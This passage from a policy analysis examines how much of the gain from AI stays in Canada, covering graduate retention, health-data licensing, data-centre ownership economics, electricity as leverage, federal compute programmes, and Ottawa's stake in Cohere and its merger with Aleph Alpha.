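Canada's gain from a graduate depends on who employs her as well as where she works. Suppose a new doctoral graduate in Montréal is choosing a job. If she goes to San Francisco, Canada keeps only the backward linkage, the universities and institutes that trained her, and taxpayers paid for much of that training. If she joins Google's laboratory in Montréal, she also spends her salary in the city. On C$400,000 a year she would pay well over C$150,000 in income tax, so the fiscal linkage is strong, but Google owns what she invents. Canada also gets the forward linkage only if she joins or starts a Canadian company, and keeps it only as long as nobody abroad buys the company.

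Statistics Canada's retention figures distinguish the first offer from the other two, but not the second from the third, because they do not include employers. The "input supplier" claim depends on the difference between the second and third.

Researchers who work at foreign labs sometimes end up at Canadian companies. Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst both worked in Google's AI group before they founded Cohere with Ivan Zhang. A researcher who spends five years at Google in Toronto learns to train large models at a scale no Canadian employer could have offered. Knowing how often such researchers move to Canadian companies would require data on where they go next.

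Founders are leaving faster than graduates. According to Marceau and colleagues, two-thirds of Canadian-led start-ups that had raised more than a million dollars had their head offices outside Canada in 2024, up from about one-third between 2015 and 2019. Nearly 40 percent of venture capital invested in Canada comes from the United States, and investors often prefer companies close to home. Mila has a stake in this argument because it wants money for its own programme to launch AI companies. But the change in founders' locations is large, and it is where Watkins would look for a missing forward linkage.

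Ottawa has spent most on researchers, the part of the AI chain that already works. In August 2026 it announced C$504 million over eight years for 64 researchers from abroad, many from American universities such as Harvard and MIT (The Canadian Press, *Canada recruits dozens of foreign scientists, researchers, poaching many from U.S*, 2026). That is about C$1 million a year for each, and not all of them work on AI. Canadian AI groups have asked for C$434 million, of which C$186 million would go to keeping top researchers and part of the rest would support new ventures, according to FIPA's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers*. The groups complained that Ottawa pays for researchers but does too little when they leave the laboratory to start a company. A professor who moves from Boston to Vancouver will train good students, but whether Canada gains more than the teaching depends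 on who hires those students.

### Data, which Canada can sell and keep

Canada has supplied data to American AI research for decades. Parliament publishes Hansard, the record of its debates, in English and French. Around 1990, researchers at IBM in New York matched more than a million pairs of sentences from Hansard and used them to train a computer to translate with statistics instead of grammar rules. Their method shaped machine translation for the next twenty years. Canada had paid the translators, and IBM used their work without paying Canada.

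Unlike staples, though, data is not used up when it is sold. A tonne of nickel that goes to Ohio is not available to a factory in Sudbury, but Hansard remained available to Canadian researchers after IBM had copied it, and many used it. When a foreign company uses Canadian data, Canada loses the forward linkage only if the contract is exclusive, or if the company gets so far ahead that nobody in Canada tries to compete.

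For health records, the terms of the contract therefore matter more than where the records go. Suppose a provincial hospital network licenses a million anonymised scans to a foreign company for C$5 million, and the company uses them to build a tool that it sells back for C$3 million a year. Over ten years, the network pays C$25 million more than it receives. If the tool saves C$10 million a year in radiologists' time, the network still gains C$75 million overall. It could have done better by asking for free use of the tool, or a share of the patents, instead of the fee. Either way, it should keep the right to license the scans to others.

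Supplying data creates modest demand for the work of preparing it. Someone has to collect medical scans, remove names and mark tumours, and radiologists in Halifax could do that work as well as anyone. But as long as provincial rules keep health records separate, Canada has less data to sell and to use itself.

Charging for data works only when the buyer wants that particular data. The Online News Act of 2023 required the largest internet platforms to pay Canadian publishers for news. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta chose to do without news and removed it from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. In November 2024 several of the country's biggest publishers, including the CBC and *The Globe and Mail*, sued OpenAI for training on their articles without permission. Even if they win completely, they might earn little future income, because a developer can train on other English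 text. Medical scans or genomes linked to decades of records from one public health system would be harder to replace.

### A 100 MW data centre

Electricity is more like a traditional staple than talent or data is. It is a natural advantage that Canada can either export directly or use to make other goods. Québec uses it to make aluminium. The province has no bauxite mines, but its smelters import alumina and export metal because hydro power is cheap. In 2007 the Anglo-Australian company Rio Tinto bought Alcan, the Montréal company that had built much of the industry. The smelters kept running and buying power, but the profits went to Rio Tinto.

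A data centre also imports nearly everything except its power. For illustration, a 100 MW version of Bell's 300 MW site in Saskatchewan would need about C$570 million for the buildings and C$3.3 billion for the machines, nearly all of them foreign. Williams and colleagues report that Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres that need more than 5 MW about 13 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly double what large customers pay now. Running day and night, the 100 MW site would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost C$114 million at that price.

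The other numbers are assumptions. The machines last five years and the buildings 20. The landlord earns 7 percent a year on the cost of the buildings, and the operator, who owns the machines, earns 5 percent a year on their cost. Half the money for the buildings pays Canadian workers and suppliers, and the other half pays for imported generators and cooling equipment. The site employs 100 people at an average of C$120,000.

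| Yearly cost, C$ million | Total | Canadians' share: foreign landlord and operator | Canadians' share: Canadian landlord, foreign operator | Canadians' share: Canadian landlord and operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 660 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator's profit | 165 | 0 | 0 | 165 |
| Electricity | 114 | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| Buildings | 28 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Landlord's profit | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
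| Wages | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 1,019 | 140 | 180 | 345 |

Canadians would receive 14 cents of every dollar the site's customers spend if foreigners owned everything, 18 cents if only the landlord were Canadian, and 34 cents if the operator were Canadian too.

The rent is C$68 million a year, of which C$28 million repays the cost of the buildings and C$40 million is profit. If the site is foreign-owned, the rent leaves the country or never enters it. If a Canadian landlord has a foreign tenant, the rent is export income. If both are Canadian, the rent only moves from one Canadian company to another, so the country's gain depends on what the tenant does with the machines and whether its customers are better off than they would have been with a foreign service.

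Tax narrows the differences, because a foreign company owes Canadian governments about a quarter of the profit it reports in Canada. If it reported all C$205 million in Canada, the tax would be about C$50 million and would raise the 14 cents to about 19. But large companies have some freedom to report profits elsewhere, and write-offs for new equipment can postpone the tax for years.

In every version, 65 cents of the dollar pays for machines that Canada doesn't make. Canadian server assemblers such as Hypertec could capture a little of that. Owning the operation is worth far more than owning the building, but it is far riskier, because the operator has C$3.3 billion in chips that could lose most of their value if a better generation arrives early. Bell chose to be a landlord at Sherwood for much the same reason. The last column would show a loss for a Canadian company that owned chips and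 misjudged how long they would hold their value.

The site would also provide few permanent jobs. If it employs 100 people, that is one job for every C$39 million invested. Williams and colleagues say that data centres create fewer jobs and add less to GDP than sectors such as natural resources, though they give no figures. Construction employs many more people, but only for a few years, so a province would have to keep building to keep its electricians employed.

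### Electricity as a bargaining chip

Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto and founder of the Creative Destruction Lab, sees an advantage in being a supplier that customers can't easily replace. He told Ottawa that Canada should gain leverage by becoming a major producer of something indispensable to building AI data centres, such as power, critical minerals or the advanced packaging that joins several chips into one (Hemmadi 2026, *Ottawa must help speed up data centre build-out, AI advisors say*). The risk of losing that input might make an American official hesitate to cut Canada off from new models.

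Staples theory does not contradict this. A country can have poor linkages and still charge a high price for something everybody needs, as the oil exporters did in 1973. But Agrawal's argument holds only if buyers cannot find the input elsewhere, Canada can credibly withhold it, and one government makes that decision.

Canada is far from dominating the supply of electricity for AI. Another adviser, Patrick Pichette of the investment firm Inovia Capital, wants Canada to build enough new capacity over seven years to generate up to 250 terawatt-hours a year, about a tenth of the electricity AI is expected to need worldwide. That would expand Canada's current output of a little over 600 terawatt-hours a year by about two-fifths. Even then, the other nine-tenths of the world's AI would run on electricity from other countries.

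Canadian provinces now offer data centres very little electricity by comparison. British Columbia is making 400 MW available over two years from February 2026, with no more than 145 MW for any one project, according to Williams and colleagues. The 400 MW is 1 percent of the data-centre capacity already running in the United States. Alberta prefers developers to bring their own power, which usually means burning Alberta's gas on site. Ontario makes developers pay for the extra load they put on the grid and requires an environmental assessment for sites above 10 MW, which can take more than a year. Québec's proposed price would discourage some customers. Hemmadi reports that Alberta and British Columbia restrict new connections, while Ontario and Québec are trying to relieve shortages by building more capacity.

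Ottawa does not control this electricity either, because provincial governments own or regulate the grids. In March 2025, Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, responded to US tariffs by putting a 25 percent surcharge on electricity sold to three American states. The next day President Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ford suspended the surcharge within hours. Ontario's threat was credible enough to get a meeting in Washington, but the US threat was bigger, and much of the harm would have fallen on Québec's smelters, which had no say in Ontario's decision.

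Canada has somewhat more bargaining power when it supplies electricity to a data centre at home than when it exports the electricity, because the customer cannot move the building. In what the economist Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain", a mining company can demand good terms before it digs, but the host government has the upper hand once the company has invested in the mine. AI data centres fit this pattern only partly, because the chips are worth far more than the building, and an owner who expects trouble can ship them out or not replace them after five years. A government that demanded too much would be left with little more than the building.

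When companies request more power than a province can supply, the province can choose among them and set terms. Electricity is only about 11 percent of the yearly cost in the illustration, so an operator might well accept a higher price to be connected sooner. Québec's proposed rate would bring in about C$57 million a year more from a 100 MW site than the current rate, which exceeds the C$40 million profit a Canadian landlord would make. For a foreign-owned site, a province may therefore gain more from charging a higher rate for power than from insisting on a Canadian landlord. When the operator is Canadian, the higher price mostly moves money between Canadians.

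Provinces could accept computing capacity as part of the payment for their electricity. Marc Etienne Ouimette, a former Amazon policy executive who advised Ottawa, proposed a federally backed cluster in which Canadian firms would build and power the data centres and reserve part of the capacity for Canadian companies and researchers. Foreign developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI could rent the rest on long contracts. This would strengthen the forward linkage, because Canadian firms would get machines they now struggle to rent. The grid limits how much they could get, though. If British Columbia set aside a fifth of its 400 MW, Canadians would get 80 MW.

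Agrawal's argument may fit minerals and chip packaging better, since fewer places can supply them. But a country that ships its ore abroad for refining gives the refiner much of the leverage, which is a version of Watkins's older point about forward linkages.

### What users gain

Canadians who use AI may gain far more than those who supply it. If innovators captured as small a share of the gains from AI as Nordhaus estimated for earlier innovations, nearly all of the benefit would go to users. Forecasters at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2025 that AI could add 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points a year to Canada's growth in output per hour over a decade. By the end, output would be about 4 to 12 percent higher, which is C$120 billion to C$350 billion a year in an economy of roughly C$3 trillion.

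The data-centre business is small beside that. If all 5.5 GW that ISED expects commercial users to need by 2030 resembled the 100 MW illustration, full Canadian ownership would keep about C$11 billion more a year in the country than full foreign ownership. This excludes fees paid to foreign model developers, which could grow larger than the rent on data centres. Still, even a fairly small improvement in how well Canadian firms use AI would be worth more than owning every server.

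Canadian data show little sign of that improvement so far. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) summarises a study by Jiang Li of ISED and Huju Liu of Statistics Canada. They linked the 2019 and 2021 waves of the agency's surveys of digital technology use to firms' business records, and compared firms that used AI with those that did not.

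Li and Liu found that firms using AI had 16.8 percent higher labour productivity than non-users of similar industry, size, age, capital, ownership and trade. But productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI. When Li and Liu accounted for each firm's productivity before adoption, the gap shrank to 10.2 percent, which means that about two-fifths of it predated adoption. When they also accounted for research spending, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and staff training in computing, which tend to accompany AI use, the gap fell to 5.1 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also found no significant link between adopting AI and short-term productivity growth.

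The last step could hide a real effect. If AI raises productivity by making a firm's data analytics more useful, then comparing only firms with the same analytics removes part of AI's effect. Alternatively, the analytics may have raised productivity and AI may have contributed nothing. The study can't show which explanation is right. Li and Liu interpret the result as evidence that firms benefit from AI when they also invest in what supports it. Firms that used data analytics were 15 percentage points more likely to have adopted AI, by far the strongest link they found, compared with 3 points for firms that trained staff in computing.

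*Waiting for Takeoff*, by the Toronto think tank The Dais, similarly found that firms that adopted AI were already more productive than their peers, and that adoption did not make their productivity grow faster.

Both studies describe an older technology. In 2021, before ChatGPT, few Canadian firms used AI, and those that did mostly ran forecasting or image-recognition software. Agents that write code or handle a whole insurance claim may have quite different effects. The results are better evidence about Canadian firms than about AI, because the weaknesses they point to remain. TD Economics' *AI in Canada* (2026) argues that small firms, fragmented markets and weak investment in software, data and other intangible assets make lasting gains harder to achieve in Canada than in the United States. A dentist with four employees, for example, has no data team to connect a chatbot to her booking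 system and may not find it worthwhile to hire one.

Li and Liu also found that Canadian ownership had a weak or negative link with adopting AI. If foreign companies' subsidiaries adopt it earlier than Canadian firms do, some of the profit from using it also goes to shareholders abroad. The subsidiaries' Canadian staff may get higher wages and their customers lower prices, which would keep part of the gain in Canada.

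### Finding out where the gains land

Statistics Canada could answer several of these questions with records it already holds. It has matched graduates to their tax returns, employers file a slip for every worker they pay, and the agency tracks which country controls each large corporation. Linking these records would show what share of Canada's AI graduates work for Canadian-controlled companies, for foreign-controlled laboratories in Canada, or for universities. The claim that Canada only supplies talent would look wrong if the share at Canadian-controlled companies rose over several years, and right if nearly all the growth were at foreign laboratories, even if every graduate stayed in Canada.

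Trade figures are harder to use. Canada's international accounts record payments for intellectual property and computer services, but they don't separate AI from other software. They also assign each payment to the country the bill comes from, and large technology companies often bill through subsidiaries. A subscription to an American chatbot sold by an Irish affiliate would count as a payment to Ireland. A survey of the biggest Canadian buyers, such as banks, telephone companies and governments, could show how much they spend on AI and which countries control their suppliers. It would miss small firms and households but would cover much of the spending.

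Provinces could require each large data centre to report its tenants, electricity use, permanent staff and how much of its capacity Canadians rent. They already decide which sites get power, so they could make reporting a condition of connecting to the grid. Hospitals and other public bodies could publish the main terms of their data licences, including the price, whether the deal is exclusive and who owns any resulting inventions.

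To measure the gains from using AI, researchers need to repeat the Li and Liu study with firms that adopted AI after 2022, following the same companies for several years before and after adoption. The new study should also track wages, prices and profits, because a rise in productivity does not show who benefits from it. A firm that handles twice as many claims with the same staff might raise their wages, cut its prices or pay its owners a larger dividend, and Canada would benefit differently in each case.

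## Can Canada afford to build its own AI?

Matching the world's best AI models would cost more than any Canadian government could spend. Canada could afford to maintain a decent model a year or two behind them, and buying enough computers to run someone else's model in an emergency would cost less than many federal programmes. People who argue over whether Canada can afford its own AI are often talking about different options among these three.

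### The price of the frontier

Leicht estimates that a frontier developer shared among allies would cost US$500 billion over four years. At the October 2026 exchange rate of about C$1.40 to the US dollar, that is C$175 billion a year, or nearly 6 percent of Canada's yearly output. If five countries split the cost evenly, each would pay C$35 billion a year. In 2024 the federal government set aside C$2 billion for AI compute over five years.

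Some private companies spend on this scale. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about US$91 billion (C$128 billion) on capital investments in 2025, mostly servers and data centres, and early in 2026 it planned to roughly double that. In 2025 it spent the equivalent of Ottawa's C$2 billion every six days. ISED counts more than 3,500 Canadian firms that develop AI. All the venture capital they have ever raised, about C$37 billion, is less than a third of what Alphabet invested in that one year.

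The comparison exaggerates the price of a model, because Alphabet's machines also run its search engine, YouTube and a cloud business. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a leading model had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. Canada could afford a billion dollars, but the final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch also estimated that OpenAI spent about US$5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments, many of which were unsuccessful. A government would need to budget for those experiments as well as the final run.

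### Public money for compute

Ottawa's 2024 compute strategy has three parts. Up to C$700 million helps companies build commercial data centres, and applicants fund the rest. This part included the C$240 million for Cohere's computing in Cambridge. Up to C$1 billion goes to public supercomputers, mainly one large new machine, with some for expanding the systems university researchers already share. The remaining C$300 million started the AI Compute Access Fund.

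ISED wants the large supercomputer running by 2031. Ottawa will choose an operator by competition, and researchers will then apply for time on the machine. The 2025 budget promised C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that, so adding up the announcements overstates the total. Bell's Sherwood site costs about C$39 million per MW, including the tenants' chips. At that rate, C$1 billion would build roughly 26 MW. Chips bought in 2031 will be much faster for the same money, but researchers need some now, so they would probably do better if the operator bought the chips in batches.

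The Access Fund pays part of smaller companies' cloud computing bills. Applicants must be incorporated in Canada, have fewer than 500 employees, and have either revenue or a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large venture capital investment (Riehl, 2026, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*). Their computing must cost between C$100,000 and C$5 million. In November 2026 Ottawa added C$700 million, bringing the fund to C$1 billion, and opened the first new round to health and life sciences projects (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*). By then the fund had committed C$118 million to 89 companies, an average of C$1.3 million each.

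These sums suit firms that adapt existing models to a particular job, such as reading scans. At an illustrative price of C$4 an hour for a good chip, C$5 million pays for 1.25 million chip-hours, or about 140 chips running nonstop for a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours, more than twice that amount.

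The fund does not add any machines, though. When compute is scarce, giving buyers more money also lets sellers charge more. The fund also helps only applicants that already have an agreement with a provider. Solomon responds that the higher rate for Canadian-owned providers, 80 percent of the bill compared with 50 percent for others, will create the demand that persuades them to build. That could work over several years, if the providers can borrow.

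| Programme | Federal money | What it pays for | At Sherwood's cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data centres | Up to C$700 million | Part of the cost of new sites | 18 MW if Ottawa paid for everything |
| Public supercomputers | Up to C$1 billion | Machines mainly for researchers | 26 MW |
| Compute Access Fund | C$1 billion | Up to 80 percent of smaller firms' bills | No new machines |
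| Budget 2026 plan | Guarantees, still under design | Lenders' and builders' risk on 500 MW | C$19.5 billion of construction and chips |

Private partnerships have proposed another 850 MW by 2030, which would cost about C$33 billion at Sherwood's rate. ISED expects commercial users to need 5.5 GW by then, which would cost more than C$200 billion. Even if the 850 MW and the budget's 500 MW do not overlap, they would cover only about a quarter of that need.

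In practice, Canada therefore usually buys AI capacity rather than building it, despite the build-partner-buy order Carney described. Ottawa builds at home on the scale of tens of MW, for researchers. It partners on the scale of hundreds of MW, by sharing the risk with private developers. It mostly leaves the remaining gigawatts to the market, where hyperscalers supply much of the capacity. The chips come from abroad at all three scales. This division is sensible for a government with Canada's budget.

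### Why a start-up cannot get a data centre financed

Scott reports that Sean Mullin told BetaKit the 500 MW plan addresses a "chicken-and-egg, Catch-22 problem". Developers need customers before they can borrow, but lenders don't trust young companies as customers.

Suppose a developer wants to build a 10 MW data centre for ten start-ups, each renting 1 MW. At Sherwood's cost, the site and its chips take C$390 million. The developer puts in C$90 million and asks a bank to lend the other C$300 million over five years, because the chips will not be worth much after that. At 7 percent interest, the repayments are C$73 million a year. Each start-up promises to pay C$10 million a year, for a total of C$100 million. After C$13 million a year for electricity and staff, the site has C$87 million left, which is C$14 million more than the loan repayments.

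If two of the ten start-ups fail and nobody takes their space, the developer has C$67 million left and cannot make the C$73 million payment. Start-ups fail often, and if each has a 40 percent chance of failing within five years, the bank should expect to lose four tenants. It could charge more interest to cover that risk, but the developer would have to raise the rent, which would cause more start-ups to fail. So the bank refuses the loan. If one large American company offers to rent the whole site at the same price, the bank will lend, and the developer will build for that company.

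Now suppose Ottawa promises to pay the rent on any space a start-up abandons until somebody else takes it. The bank lends because it can rely on the federal government's credit. If four start-ups fail halfway through their contracts, Ottawa owes C$100 million (4 × C$10 million a year × 2.5 years). If compute is still scarce, it can rent the space to others and recover, say, 70 percent. The guarantee then costs taxpayers C$30 million, and the ten start-ups get a C$390 million data centre that nobody would have built for them otherwise.

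However, start-ups are most likely to fail together, when an AI boom ends and few other tenants want the space. If all ten failed after a year and Ottawa recovered only 20 percent of the remaining rent, it would pay C$320 million. A 500 MW programme is fifty times as large, so under the same assumptions it would cost C$1.5 billion in the good case and C$16 billion in the bad one. Because a guarantee costs almost nothing in the year a minister announces it, Parliament should ask for both estimates.

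The budget mentions two kinds of promise. The backstop in the example costs money only if other buyers drop out. Under the other kind, an offtake agreement, Ottawa would contract to buy a fixed amount of compute for several years. The federally owned Canada Growth Fund made this kind of deal for carbon capture in 2023, agreeing to buy carbon credits from the Alberta company Entropy at a set price for 15 years. An offtake agreement commits more money, but it would be safer if the government had its own work for the machines. If a start-up went bankrupt, for instance, the tax agency could move its software to the idle machines from a cloud service that Ottawa now rents.

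Mullin thinks 500 MW is a lot today but may be a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. If he is right about demand, the good case is also the more likely one.

### What Cohere sells

Cohere sells to organisations, and so has avoided the most expensive part of the AI business, which is giving a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people. Its Command models write text and answer questions. Embed turns documents into lists of numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings, and Rerank puts the most useful results first. North is a workplace assistant. Cohere says customers can install the software on machines they control, so a bank could ask which of its loan contracts contain a certain clause without the question or the contracts leaving its own computers.

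Selling software that customers install themselves suits Cohere, which has less money than its American rivals. A free chatbot needs huge data centres before it earns anything, whereas a bank that installs Cohere's software pays for the chips. The bank also gets control over its data and help connecting the software to its other systems, so it may accept a model that is less capable than the best. Governments have the same reasons to buy from Cohere, but fewer suppliers to choose from. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, describes Cohere and Mistral as the only leading AI labs outside the United States and China.

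Cohere's business is small but growing quickly. Its annual recurring revenue, the value of current subscriptions over a full year, reached US$240 million, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). In October, according to Dina's *'Frontier fatalism'* (2026), the company said this revenue had grown by more than 165 percent in the year to September and that it had 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year earlier. That would mean it had about 15 customers in 2025. Either a few large contracts brought in nearly all the money then, or Cohere defines a customer narrowly.

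In October, investors valued Cohere at US$20.5 billion, excluding the new money they put in, which was about three times its value a year earlier. That valuation is 85 times the US$240 million in revenue Cohere had previously reached. Even if revenue has since doubled, the valuation is over 40 times revenue, so investors are betting on many more years of fast growth.

Cohere's models rank lower than its valuation might suggest. CFi.CN describes its Command models as open source, which puts them in a group led by Chinese open-weight models that are some months behind the best closed ones. General rankings lean heavily on mathematics, science and coding, but a bank cares more about whether a system finds the right clause, so it should test Cohere against its rivals on the bank's own files. The rankings still matter for Carney's claim that sovereignty depends on building AI at home, because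 Cohere could not now replace the best American models in the hardest work.

Cohere says it will use the new money to catch up. The full round would bring in up to C$7 billion (US$5 billion), about what Epoch estimates OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

### What Ottawa is buying

Ottawa's share of that round is up to C$1.6 billion, probably the largest federal equity investment ever in one private technology company (Scott, 2026, *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*). In return, Cohere has promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there, and keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*). Ottawa will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress.

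*Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Canada Development Investment Corporation, the federal company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms. Conservative MP Adam Chambers asked what gap the government was filling. He argued that if the terms were good, Canada's big pension funds and private investors would have supplied the money.

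His question is fair, since Nvidia and others were investing anyway. The government could answer that private investors do not ask a company to stay in Canada, so it had to pay for that itself. It is less clear how much the government got for its money. The promised spending on compute is only slightly larger than Ottawa's investment, and a company that trains models has to spend heavily on compute somewhere. If Cohere builds as Bell's tenants do, about 85 cents of each dollar will go to imported machines, probably from Nvidia, which is also a Cohere shareholder.

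The Investment Canada Act already lets Ottawa block a foreign takeover on national-security grounds, so the government did not need shares for that. The stake gives taxpayers part of any gain, and the staged payments give officials some influence until the last payment. None of the commitments the government published sets a standard for the quality of Cohere's models, so the company could meet them all and still fall further behind every year.

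### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was for a time Germany's answer to OpenAI. In 2023 it announced more than US$500 million of funding, although its revenue that year was below €1 million, according to CFi.CN. It later stopped competing to build large general models and turned to specialised software for businesses, as Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) report, but in October 2026 it released a model called Kolibri for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). Its experience is a warning to Canada, because half a billion dollars and a government's goodwill were not enough to keep a national champion near the frontier.

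Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they would combine, and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. They call the deal a merger, but a source told BetaKit that Cohere, the much larger company, is buying Aleph Alpha. Cohere's shareholders would get about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent, according to a Handelsblatt report that Mukherjee and Ersen cite. The company will keep the Cohere name and employ more than 1,000 people. Two Germans will join its leadership. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will run operations, and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach will be chief research officer.

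Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, is leading Cohere's funding round with a pledge of €500 million (C$800 million). Its cloud business, STACKIT, will host the combined company's service for customers who need sovereignty, according to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*. CFi.CN reports that the group is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. At Sherwood's cost per megawatt, the C$1.7 billion that Cohere promised to spend in Canada would build about 44 MW, enough for perhaps 30,000 chips. If Cohere used half of the German site, it would have more compute in Germany than its promise requires in Canada.

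The deal still needed regulatory approval in September, and the companies expected to complete it before the end of 2026. McIntyre wrote on 2 November that they had "recently merged", but as of early December they do not appear to have announced its completion.

### Is it still Canadian?

According to heise online's *AI Collaboration*, the plan in April was for Cohere to keep its headquarters in Toronto, with the Canadians clearly in charge. By September, the plan was for two headquarters, in Toronto and Berlin. A month later, Cohere promised Ottawa that it would maintain a Canadian headquarters, which allows for a second one elsewhere.

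Ownership is harder to establish because Cohere is private and does not publish a list of its shareholders. At the October valuation, Ottawa's full C$1.6 billion buys about 4.5 percent of the company. Schwarz's new money buys a little over 2 percent. Schwarz will also receive part of the 10 percent stake going to Aleph Alpha's owners, which new investment dilutes to about 8 percent. Schwarz could end up with as much as a tenth of Cohere, more than twice the federal share. Other shareholders include the Canadian funds Inovia and PSP Investments, the founders, and American companies such as Nvidia and Oracle. It is unclear whether Canadians hold more than half of the company.

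The two governments also have conflicting aims. Ottawa pays its highest compute subsidy only to providers with "ultimate" Canadian ownership. Europe's cloud act defines sovereignty by European ownership and control, though this definition has not been tested in practice, according to Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*. These rules cover cloud services, but no company can be mostly Canadian-owned and mostly European-owned at once. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, joked that Cohere would have German-Canadian citizenship, but the company will have trouble passing the ownership test if European officials apply it strictly.

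In its merger announcement, Cohere (2026) promises "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". One arrangement that could work is the French one, in which Thales controls the company that sells Google's cloud. A German company under European control could license Cohere's models and run them on STACKIT, and a Canadian company could do the same in Canada. Both governments could also hold copies of the models, with a right to keep using them if the other side sold its stake or withdrew.

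Who owns and leads Cohere affects who writes the next version of its software, what that version costs, and where the researchers and profits go. It doesn't affect the privacy of records at a hospital that installs the software on its own machines, because Cohere never holds those records. Cohere is a Canadian-led company with a German partner and many foreign investors. That makes it more Canadian than anything else available at this layer, but less Canadian than ministers imply when they call the investment one "for Canadians, by Canadians".

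The German partnership is also the best example so far of sharing costs with an ally. Schwarz brings money, machines and access to German manufacturers, who have sensitive data and reasons to keep it away from American suppliers. Canada could not have supplied all of that alone. ISED's list of Canada's achievements of the past year includes 11 partnerships with other countries that mention AI, but these are mostly agreements to cooperate, which are much easier to leave than a shared company.

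### How France and South Korea do it

Mistral, Cohere's closest counterpart, raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of €21 billion (C$33.7 billion), close to Cohere's C$35.7 billion. France's state investment bank holds a small stake, but French governments have helped Mistral mainly by buying from it. France and Germany planned to sign a binding agreement with Mistral and the German software company SAP by mid-2026 and to use their AI in public administration until 2030, according to Germany's digital ministry, BMDS. Germany is therefore backing both Cohere and its main rival, which reduces Germany's risk more than Cohere's.

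One advantage of a government buying an AI company's product instead of its shares is that officials who use the product every day find out whether it is any good. Canada has done some of both, but the C$1.6 billion is in shares.

South Korea, which Fortune (2026) lists with Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries building sovereign AI, set up a contest to develop its models. In August 2025 the government picked five teams, gave them chips and data, and asked for models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the leading foreign ones. It planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages. In the first round, in January 2026, it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's model contained a component from the Chinese company Alibaba.

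Canada can't hold the same contest, because ISED counts only one Canadian company that builds large general models. But Ottawa could still tie its funding to test results. Before each payment to Cohere, it could have an outside laboratory compare the company's newest model with the best open-weight model on tasks that matter to Canadian public services, in English and French. If the open-weight model won by a wide margin twice in a row, Ottawa could hold back the next payment.

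### Staying a year or two behind

Matching an older frontier model costs much less than building a new one. Epoch estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months because developers kept finding better methods. At that rate, it falls to a little over a third in one year. Last year's frontier model also cost less to train in the first place, since frontier training costs grow about 2.4-fold a year.

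Suppose the best final training run now costs US$1 billion. The best run a year ago cost about US$420 million, and matching that model with today's methods would cost about US$150 million. Matching the best model from two years ago would cost about US$22 million. If the whole effort, including experiments and failed attempts, costs five to ten times as much as the final run, as OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests, staying one year behind the best models would cost about C$1 billion to C$2 billion a year. Staying two years behind would cost about C$150 million to C$300 million a year.

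On those figures, Cohere's C$7 billion would keep it a year behind for three to seven years, if it spent the money on nothing else and its sales covered the rest of the company's costs. Staying two years behind is closer to what Switzerland did with Apertus, and Ottawa could pay for that out of its current compute budget.

These estimates come from trends that Epoch measured up to about 2024. Leading developers now publish less about their methods, so a follower has to rediscover more of them or learn them from the Chinese laboratories that still publish. Models also improve faster than they did then, so a year's delay now leaves a follower's model further behind in usefulness.

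Adapting an open-weight model would be even cheaper, probably tens of millions of dollars a year, mainly for engineers. It also gives a better model for the money as long as foreign developers keep releasing good ones. The reason to pay for training from scratch is that they might stop, and a team that has never trained a large model could not immediately start. Keeping that ability in Canada is a better reason to support Cohere than any claim that it will overtake Anthropic or OpenAI.

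### Owning only the machines

Canada could also use models built by others and own enough compute to keep essential services running. If Ottawa spent C$1 billion on a 25 MW site, it could power about 16,000 chips. Kimi K3 needs about 20 chips to load and perhaps 32 to run well, so the site could run 500 copies. If each copy handled 100 requests at once, the site could serve 50,000 public servants, nurses and teachers simultaneously. Replacing the chips every five years would cost about C$165 million a year, and electricity at Québec's proposed price would add about C$28 million. Together, that is close to C$200 million a year, less than the roughly C$300 million a year Ottawa pays the three big American cloud companies.

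This would give Canada a backup for keeping the tax system and hospitals working if it lost access to American models. It would not build an industry or keep many profits in Canada. The number of copies is a rough guess, and agents that work for hours on one task would use up the capacity much faster than people asking questions.

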